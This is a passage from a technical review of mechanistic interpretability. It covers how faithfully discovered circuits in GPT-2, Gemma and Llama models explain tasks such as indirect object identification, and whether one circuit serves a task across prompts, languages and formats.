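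The tests covered six circuits. Two came from transformers whose weights implement a known program, so the correct circuit was known in advance. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, and the docstring circuit predicts the next argument name in a Python function's description. Both came from very small transformers. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits came from GPT-2 small.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
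|---|---|---|---|
| Two known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Passing the equivalence or independence test is weak evidence, because it means only that the test detected no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real one. The failures are more informative. About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and 50% of those in the Greater-Than circuit could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

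The same circuits did much better on weaker tests. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. Ablating any of the four circuits found in trained models also did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. These circuits contain much of what matters for their tasks, even though they are incomplete and include unnecessary parts.

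Necessity was hard to measure. Ablating the IOI circuit with activations from corrupted prompts moved the output further from the model's normal output than ablating the entire model did, but this did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

### One faithful circuit for two tasks

A circuit can be highly faithful and still combine separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by mixing two tasks on purpose. One was addition, with prompts such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which a prompt states which object is in each of two boxes and the model has to name the object in one of them. They used EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and kept the top 5% of edges. They found one circuit from each task alone and a third from 600 prompts split equally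 between the tasks, then tested all three on held-out prompts:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, which suggests that the model does the two tasks in different ways. But the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task.

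This is possible because almost all of the mixed circuit's edges also appear in the single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28% are in both, 15% are only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. The edges shared by all three circuits do not seem to be enough for entity binding, because the arithmetic circuit contains all of them and scores −0.17 on that task.

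All three circuits have the same number of edges, so the mixed one contains 83% of the entity-binding circuit and 43% of the arithmetic circuit (28% plus 15%), yet it matches the arithmetic circuit's faithfulness. A budget of 5% evidently allows more edges than a task needs, and the extra edges can belong to a second mechanism.

Rai and colleagues found the same pattern with EAP-IG in all ten combinations of model and task pair they tested. Every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks, whereas single-task circuits scored below 0.30 on the other task in 13 of 20 cases. In GPT-2 small, a circuit for completing repeated sequences scored −0.47 on IOI, but a circuit found using an equal mix of the two tasks scored 0.63 on both. Actually patching each edge gave similar results for that pair.

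A circuit found on a mixed dataset does not always score well on every task in it. When Rai and colleagues used EAP on the mix of arithmetic and entity binding, the circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic and only 0.08 on entity binding. They claim that mixing can happen without lowering faithfulness, not that it always does. Addition and entity binding are clearly different tasks, so whether an ordinary dataset for a single task also contains several mechanisms is a separate question. Rai and colleagues examined it with variants of the same task, but a high score on a dataset cannot settle it.

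### Failures on single prompts

A circuit can have high average faithfulness and still fail badly on individual prompts. To look for the worst cases, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, ran published circuits on a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and measured the KL divergence between each circuit's predictions and the full model's.

For the IOI circuit, the average divergence was 0.59 when the two prompts in a pair had the same object and place. In 1% of pairs it was above 2.49, and the largest value was 8.83. One of the worst prompts described Stephen and Jacob having fun at a house and ended with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model's top prediction was "Stephen", but the circuit's was "Jacob", with a logit more than 6 above that of the next token.

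This prompt is ordinary for the task. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, and suggested that components outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. The pattern was not consistent, since several of the other bad cases involved a basketball. The Greater-Than circuit had no comparable failures. Its largest divergence was 0.60, and its most likely answers were valid years even in the ten worst cases.

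*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that the model gets wrong. If a circuit explains the model's behaviour, it should make the same mistakes. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. With mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 in this version of the test. It agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Because the test allowed only two names, the circuit gave the correct answer on the rest. Circuits found by three automated methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors.

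Errors this rare hardly affect an average. A rule that always chose the indirect object would agree with the model on 99.1% of the prompts while reproducing none of its mistakes. But rarity does not fully explain why circuits reproduce right answers better than wrong ones. Gemma-2, a Google model, got 38.4% of the discovery examples wrong on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A circuit with 1% of Gemma-2's edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers on the test questions and 54.4% of its wrong ones.

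Another possible explanation is that errors tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance can reverse. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing right and wrong answers given by similar margins. This removed the gap for Llama-3.1 on ARC-Challenge, where a circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 46.7% of the matched right answers and 54.9% of the wrong ones. On IOI, a gap remained for every circuit they tested. One exception in the original results was an EAP-IG circuit for the docstring task, which reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers.

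Zhang and colleagues then looked for components missing from the hand-found IOI circuit. They restored 63 combinations of head and token position and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. Agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind never raised agreement on errors above 41.3%.

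Some of the missing information came from the object. The extended circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed. For these, the researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object's position with what they would have read from the word "snack", and the circuit returned to the correct name in 107 cases. This fits the earlier suspicion about kisses and necklaces, although Zhang and colleagues did not establish which property of the object matters. The algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed describes what the model usually does on these prompts, but it omits the object's influence, which sometimes determines the answer.

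### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits, and this can lead them to the wrong one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by its KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model, even when the model was wrong. For the Greater-Than task, they accepted any valid year. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the second measure.

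They ran four discovery methods on four tasks in pretrained language models, and compared circuits from the same method. With resampling ablation, faithfulness misranked these shares of the pairs:

| Discovery method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in answers |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP, which learns which edges to keep | 13.2% | 1.96 percentage points |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 |
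| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 |

These losses amount to one or two prompts in a hundred, so some of the misrankings may be due to chance. The two measures also need not agree exactly, because KL divergence depends on all the model's probabilities, while the other measure depends only on its final answer. The problem was more serious with zero ablation, where faithfulness misranked 42.9% of the Edge-SP pairs, and the circuit it ranked higher gave the model's answer 11.75 percentage points less often on average.

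Geng and colleagues attribute this to what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it. One circuit may work better than another with these altered inputs without being closer to what the model normally does. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs, and the reversal also held on separate prompts. They had selected pairs with persistent misrankings and made up to 50 attempts at each, so the result shows that distortion can cause misranking but not how often it does.

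A researcher testing transfer might compare a circuit from one set of prompts with a circuit found directly on another set, and take the more faithful one as the better account of the model. If their faithfulness scores are close, the ranking may reflect the ablation more than the circuits.

### Circuits as hypotheses about stated prompts

Researchers can accept most of these results and still defend circuits by treating each one only as a hypothesis about how a model behaves on a stated distribution of prompts, under a stated ablation and measure. Wang and colleagues came close to this in 2022. They defined the distribution by its templates and word lists, reported the tests their circuit failed, and said their criteria pointed to gaps in their understanding.

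Other researchers want such reports to state more. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, extracted circuits from several versions of a transformer trained to write steps of simple proofs. Two versions seemed to share most of their important attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, but the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random. Sheng and Fu conclude that a claim about a circuit has to specify the methods used to extract it and compare it with others. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist that includes sufficiency, necessity, performance on held-out data, comparison with null baselines and stability across random seeds. An automated audit of a toy IOI explanation found evidence of sufficiency and necessity but no analysis of stability.

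A limited hypothesis can still be useful, because other researchers can use it to decide where to look and can learn from its errors. Zhang and colleagues could identify the heads missing from the IOI circuit because Wang and colleagues had specified which heads belonged to it and what each one did.

Some researchers judge interpretability by whether it helps with practical tasks, even if it doesn't recover the model's true mechanism. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task predicts success on others only if it rules out explanations that would work on the first task but fail on the others. Matching the model on 15 templates does not rule out that a circuit would fail on a sixteenth.

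Stating the distribution still leaves a difficulty, because the necklace prompt and the 884 errors all came from ordinary IOI templates. Even for those templates, the evidence supports a claim about the model's average behaviour, not its behaviour on each prompt.

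## The view that one circuit serves a task across prompts

A language model can complete a sentence correctly in many wordings that it never saw in training. It has too few components to hold a separate circuit for every possible wording. A natural explanation is that some components do general jobs, such as detecting a repeated name, and that the model uses them whenever a prompt requires those jobs. On this view, a circuit found on one template should reappear on others, perhaps with small changes.

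Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, gives two versions of this argument. The first is that a model that used a different algorithm for every input length would run out of capacity at some length and fail on anything longer. The second, a form of Occam's razor, is that a model with duplicate mechanisms takes longer to describe, so learning theory gives weaker guarantees that it will do well on new data.

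Neither argument rules out a few circuits for one task. A model with hundreds of heads could have several ways to identify an indirect object, and Wu and colleagues find that IOI circuits vary by template. The Occam argument also describes models that generalise well, but does not show that training has produced such a model. The case for a single circuit therefore depends mainly on what researchers find when they change the prompts.

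### DoubleIO and TripleIO

Nainani and colleagues ran the best-known test in late 2024, on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They wrote prompts that mention the indirect object one extra time (DoubleIO) or two extra times (TripleIO). A DoubleIO prompt might read "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary was tired, so John gave a drink to", and the right answer is still "Mary".

The algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed gives no answer here, because it removes every repeated name and both names now repeat. On a TripleIO prompt, "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice, so a looser rule that removed only the most frequent name would wrongly choose "John". If the circuit carried out only the three-step algorithm, it should not have favored the right name.

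It preferred the right name anyway, and by too much:

| Prompts | Mentions of "Mary" | Mentions of "John" | Faithfulness of the original circuit | Edges in the circuit built for these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base IOI | 1 | 2 | 0.895 | 110 |
| DoubleIO | 2 | 2 | 1.285 | 120 |
| TripleIO | 3 | 2 | 2.586 | 130 |

The score on base prompts is close to the 0.87 that Wang and colleagues reported. The other two scores are failures of faithfulness, because the circuit favours the correct answer more strongly than the model does. If the full model's logit difference on TripleIO prompts were 1.0 and the empty circuit's were 0, the model would favour "Mary" by odds of less than 3 to 1, and the circuit by about 13 to 1. The circuit leaves out something in the full model that weakens this preference on these prompts.

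Nainani and colleagues traced the excess to the input paths that the test ablates. In the full model, the heads that detect repetition can respond to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". The original circuit keeps only the input paths that matter on base prompts, where "John" is the only repeated name, so the test ablates the paths that carry information about the extra mentions of "Mary". The remaining paths direct the S-Inhibition Heads to the second "John", so the Name Mover Heads attend less to "John" and copy "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after the usual label for the second mention of the subject.

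By pruning all but the paths that matter on base prompts, the researchers had therefore done part of the task themselves, in effect choosing which repeated name the circuit would ignore. The full model receives signals about both names and has to resolve the conflict between them. That conflict never arises in the original circuit, so the circuit's correct answers do not explain how the full model arrives at its answers.

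### Whether the method built in the reuse

Nainani and colleagues then built new circuits for the two variants. Both had the same 26 heads as the original. The DoubleIO circuit added 10 edges to the original 110, and the TripleIO circuit added 20, for edge overlaps with the original of 0.92 and 0.85. Each extra mention therefore added ten edges, which suggests that the new edges carry input from the extra mentions to the existing heads. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model reuses all of the circuit's components and mechanisms and only adds inputs.

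Some of this reuse could come from the procedure, because the researchers started from the old circuit. A search that starts with 26 heads and only adds to them will end with at least 26, whatever the model does. The researchers partly addressed this by path patching all the heads again on the new prompts, which gave heads outside the circuit a chance to show an effect. After that check, it seems unlikely that the model handles the variants with an unrelated set of heads. Two random sets of 26 heads out of 144 would share only about five.

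The check is weaker evidence that the sets are identical. Path patching gives each head an effect size, but the researcher still has to decide how large an effect must be for a head to count as part of the circuit. Someone who already knows the seven classes may also recognise a familiar head more readily than an unfamiliar one. A search by someone who had never seen the original circuit would be a stronger test.

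If a circuit is a subgraph, the same heads with new inputs are a different circuit. The 110-edge and 130-edge circuits are different subgraphs, and the first is unfaithful on TripleIO prompts, so the original circuit did not transfer. The set of heads carried over and, according to Nainani and colleagues, so did the job that each one does. A researcher who knew the base circuit would have known which heads to examine on the new prompts, but would have overestimated the model's preference for "Mary" and would not have known how the model chooses between two repeated names.

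The claim that a head does the same job across prompts needs separate evidence, since a head can carry different information on different prompts. Franco and colleagues traced indirect object identification in four languages and found that prompts with the same template formed subgroups by language, which suggests that the shared components also carry language-specific signals. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) treats the result of Nainani and colleagues as proof that a circuit can be reused, but warns against assuming that reuse will either occur or fail in another setting.

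### Earlier evidence from the greater-than task

Several older studies had already found reuse in small models. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, found the Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 small. On the original prompts, about the years that a war or other event lasted, it recovered 89.5% of the model's performance. They then changed the prompts and ablated everything outside the same circuit:

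- When the event "started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", the circuit recovered 98.8%.
- When a luxury item had a price range from $1732 to a higher amount, it recovered 88.9%.
- When the prompt was a rising list of years with no sentence around it, it recovered 67.8%.

On the list of years, the model also used one more MLP block and two more attention heads. Adding them to the circuit raised recovery to 90.3%. As with the IOI variants, the circuit needed extra parts for the prompt furthest from the original, but here those parts included components as well as edges.

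Some of the model's mistakes are also evidence of reuse. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found that when an event "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model used the same circuit and predicted a later year when it should have predicted an earlier one. On other greater-than prompts, such as "1732 is smaller than 17", the model did not use the circuit, although it would have given a valid answer. It relied on other heads and MLP blocks and repeated "32". The form of the sentence seems to determine when the model uses the circuit, and its use does not always match the operation that the sentence requires.

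### The same heads in two tasks

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for circuit components that a model reuses across different tasks. They argue that if a model handled every task in its own way, a full set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

Merullo and colleagues compared IOI with Colored Objects, in which a prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Both tasks require the model to choose one of several words in the prompt and copy it. They used GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 small did poorly on Colored Objects.

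Of the 32 heads that appeared in at least one of the two circuits, 25 appeared in both, giving a Jaccard index of 0.78. The heads that detect repetition and those that copy the answer were largely the same. The main difference was in the middle of the circuit. On IOI, three inhibition heads signal to the copying heads which name to avoid. On Colored Objects, three other heads, called content gatherers, signal which object the question is about. The IOI circuit also included a negative head that lowers the logit of the wrong name. Circuits for different tasks do not always overlap this much. Merullo and colleagues note that the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small has essentially nothing in common with the IOI circuit.

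Merullo and colleagues then used the IOI circuit to correct the model's mistakes on Colored Objects, where it was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours and gave no useful signal. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative head to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% and the model made no new mistakes.

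Some of the gain is fairly trivial, because the negative head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Changing only the inhibition heads is more informative. This raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the copying heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as the account of IOI predicts. But the researchers had to supply the list of wrong colours. The experiment shows that the copying heads respond to inhibition the same way on both tasks, though the model does not produce a useful inhibition signal by itself on Colored Objects.

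### Agreement across languages

Translating a prompt changes almost every word but keeps the task the same. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) studied how Google's Gemma 2B handles subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish. One attention head in layer 13 had the largest effect in both languages. It writes a signal for whether the subject is singular or plural, and neurons in the later MLP blocks read this signal and promote the matching verb form.

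The signal lies along a single direction in the residual stream. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found this direction using English sentences. When they added it to the head's output on Spanish sentences, the model switched from singular verbs to plural ones, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. This is better evidence of a shared circuit than overlap alone, because it shows that the Spanish computation can use a signal taken from English. One late MLP block contributed much more in Spanish, so the two circuits were not identical. The study covered only two related languages and one family of models.

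Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended the comparison to 29 languages and five model families. They measured the effect of patching each attention head in each language, then correlated the sizes of these effects between languages. The correlations were higher between two languages that change the verb to match the subject than between one that does and one that does not. English, which changes the verb only in the third person singular ("she speaks"), resembled the first group more closely in those cases than in others.

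The model therefore seems to use the same attention heads when two prompts need the same grammatical operation. Gidi and colleagues looked only at attention heads. They used a rigid prompt that asks for the conjugation of a named verb, and they kept only cases that the model got right. Their results may not hold for agreement in ordinary sentences.

### Rewording and changes of format

More recent studies have tested ordinary rewording in larger models. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares circuits for prompts that ask a model to rate or classify sentences. On one task, the circuits found before and after rewording the instruction had an edge overlap of 74.9%. Circuits from two halves of the original data overlapped by 65–70%, so the rewording made no more difference than a fresh sample of prompts. Renaming the prompt's field labels as well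 gave overlaps of 39–56% in one set of comparisons, depending on how many edges were kept.

Other measurements point to a common core. According to *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), prompts that state a task as an instruction and prompts that show examples of it share an average of 73% of one class of task-related heads. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits for single prompts reuse a median of 88.6% of their components. The common core may be small when researchers count edges. In *Query Circuits*, the circuits for one IOI prompt, its paraphrases and the task as a whole shared 66 edges, with a budget of 500 edges per circuit.

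In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave Llama-3-8B the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems, and identified MLP neurons that mattered in all three formats. To test whether these shared neurons could correct mistakes, they found calculations that the model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the additions and subtractions that the model had failed in symbols. Copying activations from the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

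Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats use one circuit, which sometimes enters the wrong state. But the two runs involve the same numbers and so have the same answer. A simple classifier could read that answer from the model's activations at layer 19, and the copied neurons came from layer 16 onwards, so the copying may have transferred an answer the model had already computed. In that case the formats share a way of expressing the result, but the model could still compute it differently in each one.

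### Circuit stability

Sun proposes that a model need not use one circuit for a whole task, but should generalise better if it does. To test this, Sun divides a task into subtasks, such as adding numbers of different lengths, and measures how similar the model's circuits are across them.

The definition avoids top-k selection. For each subtask s, the soft circuit cₛ is the full set of edges with their average importance scores. Sun compares two soft circuits with Spearman's rank correlation, written K here, which is 1 if they rank the edges in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed. A model is ε-circuit stable if the following holds for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers:

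average of K(cₛ, cₜ) > ε

The average is over pairs of subtasks s and t, each drawn at random in proportion to how common it is. Two soft circuits are α-equivalent if their correlation is at least α.

Suppose a model has four edges, and their scores are 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on short additions and 0.6, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2 on long ones. The first two edges swap ranks, and so do the last two, which gives a rank correlation of 0.6. If the subtasks are equally common, half of the random pairs of problems come from the same subtask and have a correlation of 1, so the average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If only 10% of the problems are long, the average rises to about 0.93, so a rare subtask with an unusual circuit has little effect on the average.

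In this example, keeping the top two edges would give the same pruned circuit for both subtasks, even though their correlation is only 0.6. Two subtasks can also have a high correlation but different pruned circuits, because rank correlation counts every edge, and most of the 79,000 edges in a model such as Gemma-2-2B matter very little to a given task. Stability is therefore related to transfer, but a high or low value does not show whether a pruned circuit would transfer.

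### Sun's three studies

The first study covered addition in Gemma-2-2B. Sun varied the length of each number from one to eight digits, making 64 subtasks, and scored the edges with EAP-IG. At α = 0.6, the subtasks formed roughly five groups: problems with numbers of the same length, lengths that differed by one digit, a longer first number, a longer second number, or a single-digit second number.

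Addition gives the same result in either order, so a model that had learned this could use one circuit for both orders. Gemma-2-2B had different circuits for two groups of problems, those with the longer number first and those with the longer number second. Its accuracy also differed between the groups, in some cases by more than 20%. Accuracy fell smoothly as the numbers grew longer within a group, but it could drop sharply from one group to the other.

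The number of groups depends on α. At 0.4 all 64 subtasks form a single group, and as α approaches 1 each subtask becomes its own group. One could therefore use the same scores to claim that the model has one, five or 64 addition circuits. The link between the groups and accuracy is more useful than the number of groups, although Sun presents it as a correlation that might reflect a cause.

The second study tested the model phi-1.5 on Boolean expressions such as "not (True)". When an expression contains only "not" and a truth value, extra parentheses do not change the answer. Phi-1.5 nevertheless used significantly different circuits with and without them, and its performance fell by 40% when Sun added them. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the order of evaluation and therefore the answer. The model again used different circuits, but its performance held steady.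 The same was true when Sun included "or".

Sun takes this to mean that different circuits are a fault only when the subtasks call for the same procedure. That is reasonable, but it weakens stability as a predictor. The circuits differed in all three cases, but performance fell sharply in one and barely fell in the other two. Identifying the harmful difference required knowing in advance how a good model should handle parentheses.

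In the third study, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B had to judge whether statements about sports were plausible. One statement had the footballer Santi Cazorla scoring a touchdown, which belongs to other sports. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has the models reason in steps before answering, raised both their accuracy and the stability of their circuits. But Sun divided the statements into five groups at random, so the groups did not differ in kind. The stability result therefore concerns how much circuits vary between samples, as Sun acknowledges, and provides little evidence about whether a circuit carries over to a different kind of prompt.

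### Predicting failure in another format

A direct successor to Sun's work tests whether the conditional view holds when the wording changes. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same additions and subtractions in digits and in words. They defined each model's circuit for a format as the 1% of MLP units with the highest attribution scores, then compared it with the model's circuit for digits. The models' median accuracy on digits was 87.4%.

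| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the circuit for digits | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Formats with more overlap were easier for the models, and models with more overlap tended to do better. The overlaps are well above the 0.005 expected by chance, but small. If the circuits for English words and digits are the same size, their index of 0.145 means that they share about a quarter of their units.

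The circuit for digits also helped to predict which problems written in words a model would solve. The model almost always failed problems that barely engaged the circuit, and success was more likely, but far from certain, on problems that did engage it. Patching the circuit's activations gave the same pattern. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the circuit had a larger effect on problems that the model solved than on those it failed. These results support Sun's view that an ability carries over to new prompts when the circuit does.

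The prediction depends on identifying the circuit from problems the model does well on. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit built only from digit problems the model got wrong did not predict its accuracy on problems written in words. De Varda and colleagues also point out that they identified which units two formats share, but not what those units compute. Two formats could therefore use the same units in different procedures.

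## The view that different prompts use different circuits

Researchers group prompts into a task such as IOI because a person could solve them all in the same way. But training only rewards a model for predicting the next token correctly, and more than one procedure can do that. The correct answer to an IOI prompt is the second name if the subject comes first, and the first name if the indirect object comes first. A model with a separate procedure for each name order could get every prompt right without carrying out the three steps that Wang and colleagues proposed.

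Researchers who think different prompts may use different circuits look for circuits on single prompts or narrow groups of prompts, then check which prompts share one. They draw different lessons from the results. Franco and colleagues sort prompts into families and explain each family separately. Wu and colleagues suspect that a task has too many kinds of prompt for anyone to find a complete circuit for it. Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before looking for circuits.

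### Tracing a circuit from a single prompt

Methods such as EAP-IG estimate how much each edge affects the model's output and need a corrupted prompt for comparison. ACC++, which Franco and colleagues developed, needs only one ordinary run of the model on one prompt. It looks for what earlier components wrote that made each head attend to one token rather than another.

At each token, called the destination, a head computes a score for every token it could attend to, called the source:

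score(d, s) = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

Here x_d and x_s are the contents of the residual stream at the destination and source tokens, and Ω is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. The softmax function then turns the scores for all the source tokens into attention weights that add up to 1. These weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change them.

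A standard operation, singular value decomposition, splits the matrix into simpler parts:

Ω = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

Each part pairs a direction uₖ at the destination with a direction vₖ at the source, with strength σₖ. The score is high when the destination's vector points along uₖ and the source's vector points along vₖ. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs. Because the residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs, ACC++ can compute how much each earlier component wrote along each direction. One component's output along one direction is a candidate signal.

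The method then builds the circuit backwards from the answer:

1. Start with the components that directly affect the logit of the right answer.
2. For each head among them, take a pair of tokens between which it attends strongly and list the candidate signals.
3. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each signal adds to the attention weight.
4. Remove signals, largest first, until the weight falls below a threshold τ. The removed signals become edges of the circuit.
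5. Do the same for the heads that wrote those signals, and continue until no more heads remain.

For IOI, the threshold τ was 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head could attend to. This is 2.5 times the weight each token would get if the head spread its attention evenly. With ten tokens, τ is 0.25. Suppose four signals add 2.0, 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the score of one token, and the other nine tokens score 0. The head gives that token a weight of 0.86. Without the largest signal the weight is 0.45, and without the two largest it is 0.15, which is below τ. ACC++ therefore keeps the two largest signals and drops the other two.

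The resulting IOI circuits averaged 85 nodes and 154 edges in GPT-2 small, 76 and 147 in Pythia-160M, and 87 and 215 in Gemma-2 2B. A head can appear as several nodes if it attends between several pairs of tokens. The method's predecessor, ACC, produced circuits with 688 nodes and 7,086 edges in Gemma.

Unlike the usual pruning methods, ACC++ keeps a signal because a head's attention depends on it, whether or not the circuit could produce the right answer with everything else ablated. Franco and colleagues did check that the signals affect the output, and found that removing or strengthening them changed the model's performance on IOI much more than doing the same to random signals. But even if the circuits for two prompts differ, each might still be faithful on the other's prompt. The traces also stop at MLP blocks, so they show that a block wrote a signal but not what caused it to do so.

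### Families of IOI prompts

Franco and colleagues made 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. They traced a circuit for each prompt that the model got right. They defined the distance between two circuits as 1 minus their Jaccard index, and counted two edges as the same only if they also used the same direction in the receiving head. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly merged the groups of circuits that were closest on average.

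The results differed across the three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, one for each name order, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many small groups that followed the wording, with little sign of a split by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, neither name order nor wording explained the groups well. Name order had some influence, but several groups included both name orders and different wordings. An earlier version of the paper reports that two Gemma circuits for the same wording differed, on average, about as much as any two Gemma circuits for the task.

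A researcher therefore can't learn from one model which changes to a prompt will leave the circuit unchanged in another. Results from GPT-2 small alone would suggest that rewording an IOI prompt doesn't change the circuit, but in Pythia it does. In Gemma, grouping prompts by template would not be enough to get groups that share a circuit.

Franco and colleagues summarise a family with a representative circuit, the one with the smallest average distance from the others in the family. It comes from a real prompt, so its parts all played a role in the same run of the model. An averaged task circuit, by contrast, can combine edges that matter on different prompts. The representative is less useful when the circuits in a family vary widely, because it may then differ greatly from most of them.

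The families are also less distinct when circuits are compared only by which heads and MLP blocks they contain. Much of the difference between prompts lies in how the model connects these components and what they pass to each other.

### Different inputs to the same head

The representative circuits for GPT-2 small show the difference between the two name orders. One circuit comes from a prompt that mentions the subject first, "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", and the other comes from a prompt that mentions the indirect object first, "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to".

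Several heads received almost the same signals on both prompts. The main exception was head 9 in layer 9, a Name Mover Head. Franco and colleagues compared its inputs using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was negative for the signals at the final "to" and close to zero for those at the names.

The researchers interpreted each signal by finding where it was strongest in a large collection of text and having a language model describe the pattern. On the first prompt, four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the language model described as the second item in a parallel pair. A head in layer 8 writes a matching signal at the final "to", which causes the Name Mover Head to attend to "Kelly". This cue would not work on the second prompt, where the answer is the name that comes first. The signals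 on that prompt have vaguer descriptions, such as a token that completes a structure or sequence.

If these descriptions are right, they qualify the case for reuse that Nainani and colleagues made, because although the same head copies the right name in both kinds of prompt, the model selects that name in different ways. The descriptions are the weakest part of the evidence, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. The examples behind the "second item" label include many numbered variables in computer code, such as "arr1, arr2", which are very different from names like Jack and Kelly. In a statistical test, the descriptions fitted their signals better than chance for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma.

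The opposite signals could also come from a single mechanism. The S-Inhibition Heads send a position signal that indicates where the repeated name first occurred, so the signal differs between the two name orders. If one direction in the residual stream represents the choice between the first and second name, the Name Mover Head would receive opposite signals for the two orders while following the same rule.

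Swapping the signals would help decide between these explanations. Suppose a researcher inserts the signal at "to" from a subject-first prompt into a prompt with the indirect object first. If the model then prefers the second name, which is the wrong answer in that prompt, the head is probably reading the same variable in both cases. Wang and colleagues obtained their weight for the position signal from swaps of roughly this kind, which is some evidence for a single mechanism.

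The differences between Pythia's families can also be small. Franco and colleagues compared the representatives for a wording with "working at" and one with "commuting to". Most of the strong matches involved the same heads receiving the same kinds of signal, with different names or objects in the slots. The second wording repeats the word "to", and a head that responded to the repeated name in both circuits also responded to this repetition, which added a path to the second circuit. This resembles the extra inputs that Nainani and colleagues found for additional mentions of a name. The clustering separates the two wordings, but the model appears to use an existing head on one more repeated word.

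In Gemma, the representative circuits for two similar wordings had less in common. Some of the heads that appeared in both circuits received nearly identical signals in each, while others received unrelated ones.

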